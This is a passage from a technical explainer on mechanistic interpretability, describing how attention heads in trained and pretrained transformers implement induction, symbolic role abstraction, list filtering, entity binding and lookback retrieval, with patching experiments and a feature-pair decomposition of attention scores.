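In Edelman and colleagues' main task, the informative token is always the current one. In language, the word that matters may be further back, and its distance varies from one sentence to the next. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, built a task that varies this distance. All the sequences share one table of transition probabilities between tokens, but the table applies at different lags. With a lag of 1, each token depends on the one just before it, and with a lag of 3, on the token three places back. The model isn't given the lag, so it has to infer it from the sequence and then use the right earlier token.

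D'Angelo and colleagues worked out by hand how a transformer with three attention layers could do this, then compared trained models with their design. If the possible lags are 1, 2 and 3, the three layers work as follows.

1. At each position, the first layer measures how well each lag explains the token there. Its attention scores are the logarithms of the transition probabilities, so softmax turns them back into probabilities and makes them sum to one. If the current token had a probability of 0.6 after the token one place back and 0.3 after each of the other two, the attention weights would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.
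2. The second layer gathers these measurements from the whole sequence. It uses three heads, each reading every third position, because adding up neighbouring positions would mix evidence for different lags.
3. The third layer attends to the token that the best-supported lag points to. If the model has read ten tokens and the evidence favours a lag of 3, it copies the eighth token, because that one is three places before the eleventh.

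The output layer then looks up what usually follows the copied token.

The main experiments used a vocabulary of five tokens and sequences of 128 tokens. Trained three-layer models predicted about as well as the hand-built design, which matched a standard statistical method that picks the most likely lag. Two-layer models failed with every number of heads that D'Angelo and colleagues tried, and adding layers beyond the third didn't help. In models trained on lags of 3, 5 and 7, the attention patterns in the first and third layers were nearly identical to those in the hand-built design.

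The second layer is less well understood. Its patterns closely but not exactly matched the design. When the trained models had fewer heads than lags, they combined the evidence in a way that D'Angelo and colleagues could not interpret. The researchers proved only for special cases, such as two possible lags, that the true lag receives the most evidence on average, and they relied on simulations for the rest.

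The third-layer head is strong evidence for the feature-matching claim. Its scores depend on something like "a lag of 3 fits this sequence best", which is not a property of any single token, so the model has to compute it from the whole context. The evidence for generality is weaker. The choice of lag is a rule about positions that works for any sequence of the five tokens, but the first layer and the output layer store a memorised transition table for those particular tokens, with no entry for a new one.

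### Partial matches and the start token

The head in the opening example puts all its weight on exact matches, which works badly if they are rare. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) studied sequences in which the next token depends on the previous two, in order. With five possible tokens there are 25 such pairs, and a short sequence may contain the current pair only once or not at all. Early statistical language models had the same problem, and researchers addressed it by smoothing, or blending the sparse counts for long contexts with more plentiful counts for shorter ones.

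An induction head can do something similar without any extra parts. In the version that D'Angelo and colleagues describe, two first-layer heads copy the last two tokens to each position, and a second-layer head compares every earlier pair with the current one. The score for a position is $\beta_1$ if the more recent token of the pair matches, plus $\beta_2$ if the older one does. The predicted probability of a token $m$ is then

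$$\hat p(m)=\frac{e^{\kappa}/|V|+\sum_{s:\,x_s=m}e^{\text{score}(s)}}{e^{\kappa}+\sum_{s}e^{\text{score}(s)}}$$

where $s$ runs over the earlier positions with a full pair before them, $x_s$ is the token at position $s$ and $|V|$ is the number of possible tokens. The terms with $\kappa$ come from a special token at the start of the sequence, and without such a token they disappear.

If both $\beta$s are 2, a full match has a weight of $e^4$, or about 55, a half match has about 7.4, and a position with no match has 1. In a sequence with one full match, eight half matches and sixteen positions with no match, these groups receive 42%, 46% and 12% of the attention. Without the full match, the half matches receive most of the attention. With very large $\beta$s, nearly all the attention goes to the best matches available.

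The same thing happens in the sequence a b a a b a b a, where the context is a single token. If a match adds nothing to the score ($\beta = 0$), the head averages over every token except the first, which has no predecessor, and gives b a probability of 0.43. The probability is 0.59 with a $\beta$ of 1 and 0.68 with a $\beta$ of 2, and it approaches 0.75 as $\beta$ grows. The two counting methods from the beginning of this section roughly correspond to a $\beta$ of 0 and a very large $\beta$.

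Attending to the start token is a second way to smooth. In these experiments, its vector is an even mixture of the possible tokens, so attending to it pulls the prediction towards equal probabilities. If it receives as much attention as two exact matches, b gets 2/3 in the example, the same as adding one to each count. A third of the head's attention would then go to a token that contains no information about the sequence. This would look like an attention sink on a heatmap, but removing that attention would change the prediction. D'Angelo and colleagues set the start token's vector by hand, so we can't conclude that sinks in large language models smooth predictions in the same way.

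They compared the formula with trained two-layer models, including a standard transformer with feed-forward layers. In one version of the task, the probabilities after each of the 25 pairs were unrelated to those after the other pairs. Models without a start token spread their attention over partial matches, while models with one attended mostly to exact matches and the start token. Both kinds of model made predictions close to the best possible.

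In the other version, pairs that ended in the same token tended to have similar continuations, so a partial match was evidence about what came next. The trained models used partial matches even when they had a start token, and they predicted better than every add-a-constant method they were compared with. They also gave more weight to a match on the recent token than to one on the older token, consistent with how the data was built. A hand-built model with two adjustable numbers, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, did about as well as the fully trained ones.

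These heads perform a soft lookup, with the exact lookup as an extreme case. The operation is still general, because in the models whose weights were easiest to read, the second layer used the same test for every token to check whether two tokens were identical. But the task encourages this, since all five tokens are interchangeable in the data, unlike words in ordinary text, many of which nearly always play the same part in a sentence.

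### The ABA and ABB task

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) tested what happens when this kind of uniformity breaks down. Their models saw one example of a pattern and had to complete a second. After "cup tree cup lamp door", the answer is "lamp", because the first three words follow the pattern ABA. After "cup tree tree lamp door", the pattern is ABB and the answer is "door". The actual tokens were arbitrary, and in the basic version of the task Li and Webb drew four new ones at random for every prompt, so the rule could not be inferred from any single token.

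Li and Webb trained transformers with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Three first-layer heads detected whether a prompt followed the pattern ABA or ABB. From the third token, they attended to the matching earlier token, which is the first in ABA and the second in ABB. Li and Webb then patched the heads' outputs between prompts with different rules but the same third token, such as "lamp cup cup" and "cup lamp cup". This shifted the models' answers towards the other rule, so the outputs carried information about the pattern and not just the word "cup". The outputs were also similar for all prompts with the same rule, regardless of the tokens. Heads of this type, called symbol abstraction heads, also appear in the pretrained model Llama 3.

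A second mechanism applied the rule. At the last position, the early layers represented which of the two final tokens had role A and which had role B. Later layers used the rule to turn this into a representation of which token was the answer. Li and Webb checked this by training simple classifiers on ABA prompts and testing them on ABB prompts, and vice versa. When tested on the other rule, the classifiers identified the role perfectly in the first five layers and the answer perfectly from the eighth layer on. Pretrained language models seem to apply such rules with other kinds of heads, so the small models reproduce only part of that mechanism.

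### Swapping the role

To compare many models, Li and Webb needed a single measure of whether a model represents the roles independently of the tokens. They averaged the residual stream at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts and, separately, over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. Call these averages $\hat e_A$ and $\hat e_B$, since the third token has role A in the first case and role B in the second. On a new ABA prompt, they changed the residual stream $z$ at that position to

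$$z \leftarrow z-\hat e_A+\hat e_B$$

in every layer at once, and did the reverse on ABB prompts. The tokens themselves stayed the same. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model then gives exactly the answer that the other rule would require.

Averaging over many different tokens largely cancels out whatever is specific to one token. The swap can work on new prompts only if the model represents the role in much the same way for all tokens and later layers use that representation. A high flip rate is therefore good evidence that the same operation works whatever the tokens are.

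Li and Webb varied the training data in four ways.

| What they varied | Least diverse data | Flip rate | More diverse data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Vocabulary size | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Number of rules | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Tokens tied to one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

The first result is the least surprising, because models trained on very few examples got the training prompts right but failed on new ones. The vocabulary comparison is more informative, because models with a 100-token vocabulary solved new prompts, but their flip rate was only 5% when they first became accurate. With ten rules instead of two, the flip rate was 95% at the same vocabulary size. However, the patterns in the ten rules were also longer, with five tokens (such as ABCBA) instead of three.

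The last row of the table is relevant to the concern about ordinary words. In the most extreme condition, half of the tokens appeared only in role A during training and the other half only in role B. A model could then identify the rule without comparing tokens, because a B token in third position means the rule is ABB. As more tokens were tied to a role, the flip rate fell from 98% to near 0%, but accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed near the maximum and so did not distinguish the models.

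For these models, Li and Webb computed the role averages on ordinary prompts, where accuracy was near-perfect, but counted flips on unfamiliar prompts in which the tokens had switched roles. The near-zero flip rate could therefore partly reflect the change of prompts, and we can't tell from this result how the swap would have worked on ordinary ones.

Accuracy on the switched prompts is easier to interpret, because a model that has learned "a B token in third place means ABB" will apply the wrong rule when B tokens fill role A, while a model that compares tokens shouldn't be affected. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, models trained without role-bound tokens passed this test. Models trained entirely on role-bound tokens failed it, which is strong evidence that they had learned a shortcut.

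With larger vocabularies, models passed the reversed-role test even when every training token had been tied to one role, plausibly because memorising the roles of 10,000 tokens is harder than learning one comparison. But a pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a model could also sort tokens into two groups and choose the final token from the same group as the third. This strategy gives the right answer both on training prompts and after the roles are reversed. Prompts with all four tokens from the same group would distinguish it from comparison.

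### The role-based solution can come late

In models with small vocabularies, flip rates eventually rose sharply as training continued after the models first became accurate, although accuracy had hardly any room left to improve. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the 12-layer model had a flip rate of 0% when it first became accurate, and the rise came only after about 6.5 times as many training steps.

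A much smaller model, with two layers and two heads per layer, took more steps than the large model to become accurate, but unlike the large model, it already had a flip rate of 96% at that point. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacks the capacity for the first kind of solution and has to learn the role-based one directly.

They describe the early solution as statistical but did not work out what it is. No token is tied to a role in this version of the task, so single-token statistics can't give the answer, and the early solution has to compare tokens somehow. It could store a separate comparison for each pair, since 50 tokens form only 2,450 ordered pairs. It could also represent the rule at some position other than the third, where the swap would miss it. A flip rate near zero shows that the model lacks one kind of general representation, but it doesn't show that the model has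 no rule.

### Binding names to attributes

Li and Webb repeated several of these tests on a binding task. The model reads two pairs and a query, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and has to answer "tall". Here too, the actual tokens were arbitrary and the pairings were new each time. An earlier proposal is that language models give both members of a pair the same internal label. The model can then answer a query by finding the name's label and retrieving the attribute that shares it.

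Li and Webb swapped the average activation for "the query is from the first pair" with the one for "the query is from the second pair". They computed the averages with half of the names and tested the swap on the other half. The transformer then gave the other pair's attribute in 100% of cases. The rate at which the swap changed the answer this way was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and near the maximum with every larger vocabulary. It fell to 44% when each token served only as a name or only as an attribute.

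The swap shows that a label in the model controls which attribute it retrieves, and that a label computed from some names also works for others. But there were only two pairs, always in the same places, so the label may just mean "first pair" or "second pair". Such a label is enough to solve the task, and using it counts as a structured operation in the sense used here. The experiment doesn't test whether the model could keep track of a dozen people whose attributes are scattered across a page.

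### The same results without attention

Li and Webb also tested whether these solutions depend on the transformer's design by changing one design feature at a time on the ABA and ABB task with 10,000 tokens. The standard transformer reached a flip rate of 100%, as did a variant with separate feed-forward weights for every position and another that used the same matrix for queries, keys and values. A third variant, which replaced the dot product between queries and keys with a small learned network, reached about 90%.

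Li and Webb then removed attention. A plain feed-forward network, which received all the token vectors joined into one list, reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. Like the transformer, it lost this ability as more tokens were tied to one role, and with a small vocabulary it did worse on the reversed-role test. It needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. A similar network also reached 100% on the binding task. They conclude that diverse data, not architecture, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms.

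The conclusion about data has good support within these tasks. The conclusion about architecture needs more caution, because the tasks don't require what attention does best. In the first task, every input has five tokens. The rule depends on whether the third token equals the first or the second, and the answer is always the fourth or the fifth. The plain network has a fixed place for each position, so it can learn to compare those places without searching for a match.

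An attention head uses the same query and key matrices at every position, so in principle it can find a match at any position. The plain network, which takes only 16 tokens, would have to learn a separate comparison for each possible arrangement. A harder test would use a longer input and vary the example's position, including positions where it never appeared during training.

The two flip rates of 100% also measure somewhat different things. In the transformer, Li and Webb changed only the residual stream at the third token, so later layers still had to carry the altered role to the position where the model produces its answer. The plain network has no separate stream for each position, and they added the swap vector to its entire internal state. That vector could include information about which final token to choose, as well as the role of the third token. Li and Webb say they don't know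 how the network implements its solution.

The result shows that a structured solution to a short task does not prove that attention produced it. For the transformers, the evidence for attention's involvement comes from patching the three first-layer heads, not from the flip rate.

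## Interventions on heads in pretrained language models

Researchers don't know in advance which heads in a pretrained language model take part in a given task. To find out, they change what particular heads compute while the model processes a prompt. Most of the evidence for structured computation in pretrained models comes from such experiments.

### How a patching experiment works

The prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. An activation patching experiment can use these two prompts.

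1. The model reads the altered prompt, and the researcher records the output of one attention head at the last position.
2. The model reads the original prompt, but the researcher replaces that head's output at the last position with the recorded one. Later layers work with whatever results.
3. The researcher compares the model's preference between the two names with its preference in an ordinary run.

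The usual measure is the difference between two tokens' logits, the scores a model gives possible next tokens before softmax turns them into probabilities. Suppose "Mary" scores 15 and "John" 12 in an ordinary run, and 14 and 13.5 after the patch. The patch has cut the lead of "Mary" from 3 to 0.5, so the head carries some of the information that separates the two prompts. If the lead had stayed at 3, either the head would be irrelevant to the difference between the prompts or other heads would have compensated for the patch.

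The choice of prompts determines what the result can show. With this pair, a head that only passes on the finished answer "John" would have the same effect as a head that helps work it out. Several of the experiments below avoid this problem by using pairs for which the hypothesis predicts an answer that is wrong for both prompts, because copying a finished answer can't produce one. Most of them also leave out prompts the model gets wrong, so they describe only what the model does when it succeeds.

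### The indirect-object circuit and its correction

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used interventions to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about John and Mary. The task is called indirect object identification, because the missing name is the person who receives the drink. The explanation covers 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. The main steps are these:

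- At the second "John", several heads, including induction heads, detect that the name has occurred before.
- Heads in later layers, called S-inhibition heads (S for "subject"), carry this information to the last position.
- There it changes the queries of the name-mover heads, which attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The circuit finds the answer by elimination, choosing the name that doesn't repeat. This is an operation over roles, since it doesn't matter which names fill them. Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit's 26 heads reproduce the model's behaviour, whether the circuit omits heads that the model uses, and whether it includes any it doesn't need. The results supported the explanation but also revealed gaps in it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured the model's own accuracy on the task at only 79.7%.

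One gap concerned what the induction heads pass on. They pass on the repeated name, and they also seemed to pass on a signal about where that name had first appeared. The original analysis called this a positional signal but did not identify what it consisted of.

In 2024, other researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the attention output of layer 5 at the second "John" into features, then removed the features one at a time. Hundreds were active on at least one of 100 prompts, but only three reduced the correct name's average lead by more than 0.2 when removed. All three were active on repeated names, depending on whether the name had first appeared before or after "and".

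The researchers then tested this idea without the autoencoder. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from prompts that had other names and extra filler text. This changed the names' positions and the distance between them, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". About 93% of the correct name's lead remained, on a scale where setting the outputs to zero counts as 0%. When they instead changed only "and" to "alongside", about 43% remained.

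The signal is therefore mostly a relation to one particular word. The operation works for different names but relies on a common way of joining them. An attention pattern would not have shown this, because the three features came mainly from a single induction head, which appears to do ordinary induction in either case.

The correction also affects the next step. If the repeated name came after "and", the S-inhibition heads reduce attention to it, as the original account describes. If it came before "and", as in the example, they work partly by increasing attention to the other name. The autoencoders for some other layers lost too much information for the same analysis, so nobody has yet checked the whole circuit this way.

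### Roles and tokens in Llama 3 70B

Learned associations could help a model somewhat with names in a familiar kind of sentence, but they are little help with random tokens. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B, a pretrained Meta model with 70 billion parameters, on the ABA and ABB task, a version of which Li and Webb later used to train small models. Each prompt contained two complete examples and an incomplete third, all made of random English tokens from the vocabulary. The model answered correctly 95% of the time.

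To find out how, they used two kinds of prompt pairs. The two prompts in a pair either contain the same tokens in different roles or follow the same rule but have different answer tokens. The words below are illustrative, and the right answer to each prompt is in brackets.

| Pair | Patched prompt | Source of the activation | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different roles | river coin river, salt drum salt, glove fern (glove) | coin river river, drum salt salt, fern glove (glove) | fern |
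| Different tokens | river coin river, salt drum salt, glove fern (glove) | river coin river, salt drum salt, fern glove (fern) | fern |

In the pair with different roles, "glove" is the right answer to both prompts. The third word, "river", is also the same in both, but it has role A in one and role B in the other. If a head's output represents the role, patching it should make the model apply the ABB rule to "glove fern" and answer "fern", which is wrong for both prompts. Patching a head that represents only the word "river" or the answer "glove" would not have this effect.

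The patching experiments identified three kinds of head, and their attention patterns fit the roles that Yang and colleagues propose for them.

**Symbol abstraction heads** are in the early layers and act at the third token of each example. Like the heads of the same name in Li and Webb's small models, they attend to the earlier copy of that token. According to the proposal, they retrieve the copy's position within the example but not the token itself, so first position represents role A whatever the token is.

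**Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers, act at the last position of the prompt. They attend to the third token of each complete example and predict the next role in the sequence, whereas an ordinary induction head predicts the next token.

**Retrieval heads**, in the later layers, turn the predicted role back into a token by attending to whichever token has that role in the incomplete example and copying it. These heads were identified using the pair with different tokens.

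Yang and colleagues also tested whether the model needs the heads. They ablated them cumulatively, starting with those with the largest patching effects. For all three kinds of head, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. In a control, they instead ablated the head with the smallest patching effect in the same layer as each original head, and they had to remove almost every head in the model before the probability fell as far.

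This shows that the patching scores pick out heads the task requires, but the control is lenient because heads with the smallest effects may do little on any prompt of this kind. A stricter control would remove heads that are just as important for other tasks, to see whether the damage is specific to this task.

Symbolic induction heads resemble function-vector heads more than they resemble induction heads. Across the model's heads, the symbolic induction score had a correlation of 0.82 with the function-vector score and 0.13 with the induction score. A function vector is a representation of a task that researchers obtain by combining the outputs of function-vector heads over many prompts, and it can be moved to other contexts. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations showed that function-vector heads matter most for learning a task from examples. The high correlation suggests that some of them do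 this by continuing a sequence of roles.

However, Yang and colleagues computed the function-vector scores on the same ABA and ABB prompts, and two causal measures of importance on one task should agree to some extent. We can't tell from this result whether the same heads also produce function vectors for unrelated tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word.

The role representations also retain some information about the specific tokens. Yang and colleagues compared head outputs across 40 sets of tokens, each arranged in four prompts so that the same token appeared in both roles. The outputs of symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads were most similar when the role matched, but they were also somewhat similar when only the token matched. The researchers therefore describe the mechanism as an approximate form of symbol processing. They suggest that the remaining token information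 might explain why language models reason better about some content than about other content with the same logical form.

The samples were small, with 20 prompts for the patching scores and another 20 for the ablations. The effects were large enough that the overall result probably doesn't depend on the choice of prompts, though the ranking of individual heads might.

### Heads that filter a list

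*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) studies an operation that depends on what words mean, whereas the ABA task depends only on whether two tokens are identical. For example, a prompt lists a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen, then asks for the fruit. In a later version of Llama 70B, certain heads in the middle layers attend from the last token of the prompt to "peach".

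The researchers moved only the query of such heads from one prompt to another. Suppose the first prompt asks for a fruit, and the second lists a plum, a van, a chair and a sock and asks for the vehicle. With the query from the first prompt, the heads attend to "plum" instead of "van", and the model tends to answer "plum". That word doesn't occur in the first prompt and is the wrong answer to the second, so the query must represent something like "is a fruit". Sen Sharma and colleagues call these filter heads, after the filter function in many programming languages, which selects the list items that meet a condition.

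Moving the query of a single head often had too little effect, partly because other heads counteracted it. So the researchers used 1,024 examples to search for a set of heads with the strongest combined effect. For questions about kinds of object, they found 79 heads, less than 2% of those in the model. They then moved the queries of the same 79 heads on prompts that asked about other properties.

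| Property in the question | Prompts on which the model chose the predicted item |
|---|---|
| Kind of object | 86% |
| A person's profession | 84% |
| Country of a landmark | 58% |
| A person's nationality | 50% |
| Rhyme | 4% |

The figure for objects is the least surprising, because the researchers searched for exactly this effect. The result for professions is stronger evidence of generality, since they didn't search again. Rhymes are a clear limit to that generality. The test included only prompts that the model had answered correctly, so the model must find rhyming words in some other way.

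The query still worked in 80% of cases when the list in the original prompt contained no fruit, so it represents the condition and not a particular answer. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" gave a query that selected items of either kind in 65% of cases. Queries also transferred from one-line lists to bulleted ones and between languages. The effect stayed close to 80% with seven wrong items in the list.

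Sen Sharma and colleagues also swapped the keys of two items after moving the query. In 78% of cases, the model then chose the item that had received the fruit's key, even though that item was neither a fruit nor what the question asked for. This is direct evidence for the feature-matching claim, because the model chose the item whose key had a property matching the condition in the query.

To test whether the model needs these heads, the researchers let them attend only to the start token from the last position. On prompts that the model had previously answered correctly, accuracy at selecting an item fell to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% when they did the same to random heads. When the options had letters and the model had to answer with one, accuracy fell to 0.4%. But accuracy remained high for counting the matching items (90%) and for checking whether there were any (99%). These tasks seem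 to involve the same operation, yet the model largely does them without the filter heads identified for them.

The query also does not always represent the condition separately from the rest of the instruction. In questions about the first or last item of a kind, the query transferred poorly to other tasks. It seems to mix the condition with the instruction to take the first or last match.

Filter heads differ from the heads described so far. When the researchers moved the queries of 79 function-vector heads instead of those of filter heads, the model chose the predicted item in only 0.2% of cases. It never chose that item when they used ordinary induction heads.

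Moving the query had almost no effect when both prompts put the question before the list, although the model answers 99.3% of object questions correctly in either order. Sen Sharma and colleagues proposed that when the question comes first, the model checks each item as it reads it and marks the ones that match, so that at the end it only has to look for the mark.

To test this, they planted a mark on an item that satisfied neither question by replacing its internal states with those from a prompt that had asked for its category. They also replaced every other item's states with ones from a prompt whose condition that item didn't meet. When they patched the last two positions in early to middle layers as well, the model consistently chose the marked item regardless of either question. The planted mark had little influence when the question came after the list.

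So the model has at least two ways to filter a list. A failed patching experiment doesn't show that a model lacks a structured operation, since the model may perform it at another position or an earlier stage. We also can't describe the mechanism of a task from one prompt format alone.

### Labels that keep pairs apart

A filter can check each item separately, but many questions depend on binding, meaning which items go together. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt studied binding with short texts that each contain new pairings of people and places. For example, a text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model must then answer where one of them lives.

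They proposed that the model adds the same label, or binding ID, to both members of a pair. For example, "Alice" and "France" might share one label, and "Bob" and "Thailand" another. Li and Webb later tested this idea in small models.

If labels are vectors that the model adds to its activations, we should be able to measure the difference between two labels. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the average activation for countries in the first pair from the average for countries in the second, which leaves mostly the difference between the labels. They then added this difference to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the labels without changing the countries.

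In Meta's LLaMA 30B, swapping the countries' labels reduced accuracy under the original pairing from 99% to 0% for questions about the first person and from 100% to 3% for questions about the second. Swapping the people's labels instead had a similar effect. After both swaps, each person again shared a label with the right country, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

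Labels also carried over between tasks. In texts with three pairs, where guessing would be right a third of the time, labels measured on the same task gave 88% accuracy. Labels from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, but those from short biographies gave only 47%. One question-answering task seemed to involve a different mechanism. Feng and Steinhardt changed the residual stream rather than the output of particular heads, so they could only speculate that attention heads compare the labels.

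### Lookbacks

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model finds and uses such labels. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. In the basic version, neither character sees what the other does, so the model should answer "unknown" when asked what one character believes the other's container holds.

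They describe the basic operation as a lookback. The model copies one piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits next to the payload, which is information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the position where the model will need the payload. A head forms its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses, and it retrieves the payload when the two match. In an induction head, by contrast, only the earlier position receives copied information, and the query comes directly from the current token.

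Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, uses two lookbacks to answer a question about Carla and the cup. The reference information consists of ordering IDs, which are labels for whether a character, object or drink came first or second in the story.

1. **Finding the drink's label.** The labels of the character and the container reach the position of the corresponding drink, where they serve as an address in layers 33 to 38. The question supplies the same labels as a pointer. The match brings back a third label, "second drink".
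2. **Finding the drink.** "Second drink" now acts as a pointer itself. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses it to retrieve the word "coffee".

The clearest test uses a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer to the same question is "tea". Copying the residual stream at the last position from this story into the original one after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", because the model had already retrieved the word. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer". That answer is wrong for both stories, but we would expect it if those layers hold only the label "first drink", since the first drink in the original story is beer.

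Each experiment used 80 cases that the model had answered correctly, and the effects were consistent across them. Prakash and colleagues also report results for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and a Llama model with 405 billion.

Another version of the task adds a sentence saying that one character can see what the other does. The model seems to use a further lookback to connect this sentence with the question. Between layers 24 and 31, changing only the sentence or only the later text had no effect, but changing both together produced the new answer. This is consistent with the model matching an address to a pointer. With only two characters, though, the researchers couldn't determine exactly what information the model retrieves.

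The main result has the same limitation as Li and Webb's binding test, since labels for "first" and "second" are enough when there are only two pairs.

### Retrieval by order, by word and by pointer

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) increased the number of item groups to as many as 20 and found that models retrieve bound items in three ways at once.

In a short version of their experiment, the original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and the question asks what Tim loves. The second text is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and the question asks what Ann loves. The researchers copy the residual stream at the last position, just before the model retrieves the answer, from the second text into the original. Each way of retrieving the answer then predicts a different output.

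| Way of retrieving | What the patch carries over | Predicted answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| By order | "second group" | jam |
| By word | "the group with Ann" | ale |
| By pointer | a direct reference to "pie" | pie |

The third way solves a problem that the causal mask creates. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model must find the name "Tim", but "tea" comes after "Tim" in the text, so no information about tea can reach the position of "Tim". The model can store a reference to "Tim" at the position of "tea", then retrieve it when "tea" appears in the question and use it to find the name.

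To check that the patch carries a reference and not the finished answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", which doesn't occur in the original. The patched model didn't output "cod", but it did when they patched one layer later, after retrieval had begun.

With 20 groups, retrieval by order was reliable only near the two ends of the list. In Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, it controlled the answer for the first and last groups but explained only about 20% of answers for the middle ones. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the one indicated by order, so the model seems to represent position only roughly. Retrieval by word and by pointer were much more precise, and the model relied on them more in the middle of the list. Retrieval by word mattered most when the answer was the last item in its group, and retrieval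 by pointer mattered most when it was the first.

The decline in the middle became steeper as the list grew from 3 to 20 groups. This explains why studies with two or three pairs had found that order alone was enough. The same overall pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and, in the two models tested more widely, on all ten binding tasks.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three ways into a formula for the score of the answer in group $i$:

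$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\!\left(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\right)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups selected by order, word and pointer, and each $w$ is a learned weight. The order term is a bell curve $\mathcal N$ centred on group $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ can vary along the list. The other two terms each add to the score of a single group.

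Softmax turns these scores into predicted probabilities. On one of the tasks, their similarity to Gemma's own answers was 0.95, where 1 means identical distributions. A version that always chose the group given by order scored 0.44, slightly worse than the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely. Replacing the bell curve with a sharp position lowered the full formula's score to about 0.85.

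These scores come from an artificial conflict. The patch made the three ways point to different groups, but in an ordinary prompt they all point to the same one. When the researchers made order agree with the pointer or the word that the model relied on most, the model consistently chose the group they pointed to. The low score for order alone therefore doesn't mean that models usually get such questions wrong.

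Blocking attention gives more direct evidence that attention heads carry these labels. When the researchers stopped the last position from attending to the key word of the question in layers 11 to 16, accuracy fell from 98% to 37%, and to 8% when they also blocked attention to the next token.

All three ways of retrieving are structured in the sense that they don't depend on particular names or drinks, but the number of items and the length of the text limit them. Gemma behaved much the same with a little filler text between the groups, but as the filler grew longer, retrieval by word weakened and retrieval by order became less precise. At about 10,000 tokens of filler, the model had almost no usable order information for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why language models often overlook information in the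 middle of a long text.

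## Attention scores split into pairs of features

When Sen Sharma and colleagues moved a filter head's query from one prompt to another, the head selected a different item, so the query must have contained the condition for selecting an item. That experiment treats the query as a whole. Researchers can also split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one from the current position and one from the earlier position, to see which properties matched.

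### The score as a sum over feature pairs

Before scaling, the score between a query position and a key position is $x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k$, where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has rewritten both vectors as sums of features:

$$x_q=\sum_i a_i f_i,\qquad x_k=\sum_j b_j f_j$$

Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the autoencoder's dictionary, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the strengths of the features at the two positions. Substituting the sums and multiplying out gives

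$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k=\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\,w_{ij},\qquad w_{ij}=f_i^\top W_{QK}\,f_j$$

Feature strengths change with the text, but the pair weight $w_{ij}$ depends only on the head's matrices and the dictionary. When both features are present, the pair raises the score if $w_{ij}$ is positive and lowers it if $w_{ij}$ is negative. A feature adds nothing, however strong it is, if no feature present at the other position has a nonzero pair weight with it.

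For example, take a dictionary with only two features. The head has a pair weight of 0.5 for the first feature with itself, 1.5 for the second with itself, and zero for mixed pairs. The current position has feature strengths (2, 1), one earlier token has (3, 0), and another has (0, 2). The table leaves out the scaling.

| Strengths at the current position | Score of the token with (3, 0) | Score of the token with (0, 2) | Attention weights |
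|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 50% and 50% |
| (2, 2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 2 × 1.5 = 6 | 5% and 95% |

Raising one feature at the current position moves nearly all the attention to the second of the two earlier tokens, although neither of them has changed. An attention heatmap would show this shift but not which feature caused it.

One dictionary for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features, which makes about 600 million possible pairs for every head. Only a small share of the features is active at any position, so far fewer pairs contribute to the scores on a given text. In *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Wynrow and Sharkey (2024) expected most pairs to add only noise that makes no difference after softmax, so they masked the table of pairs to find the ones that matter.

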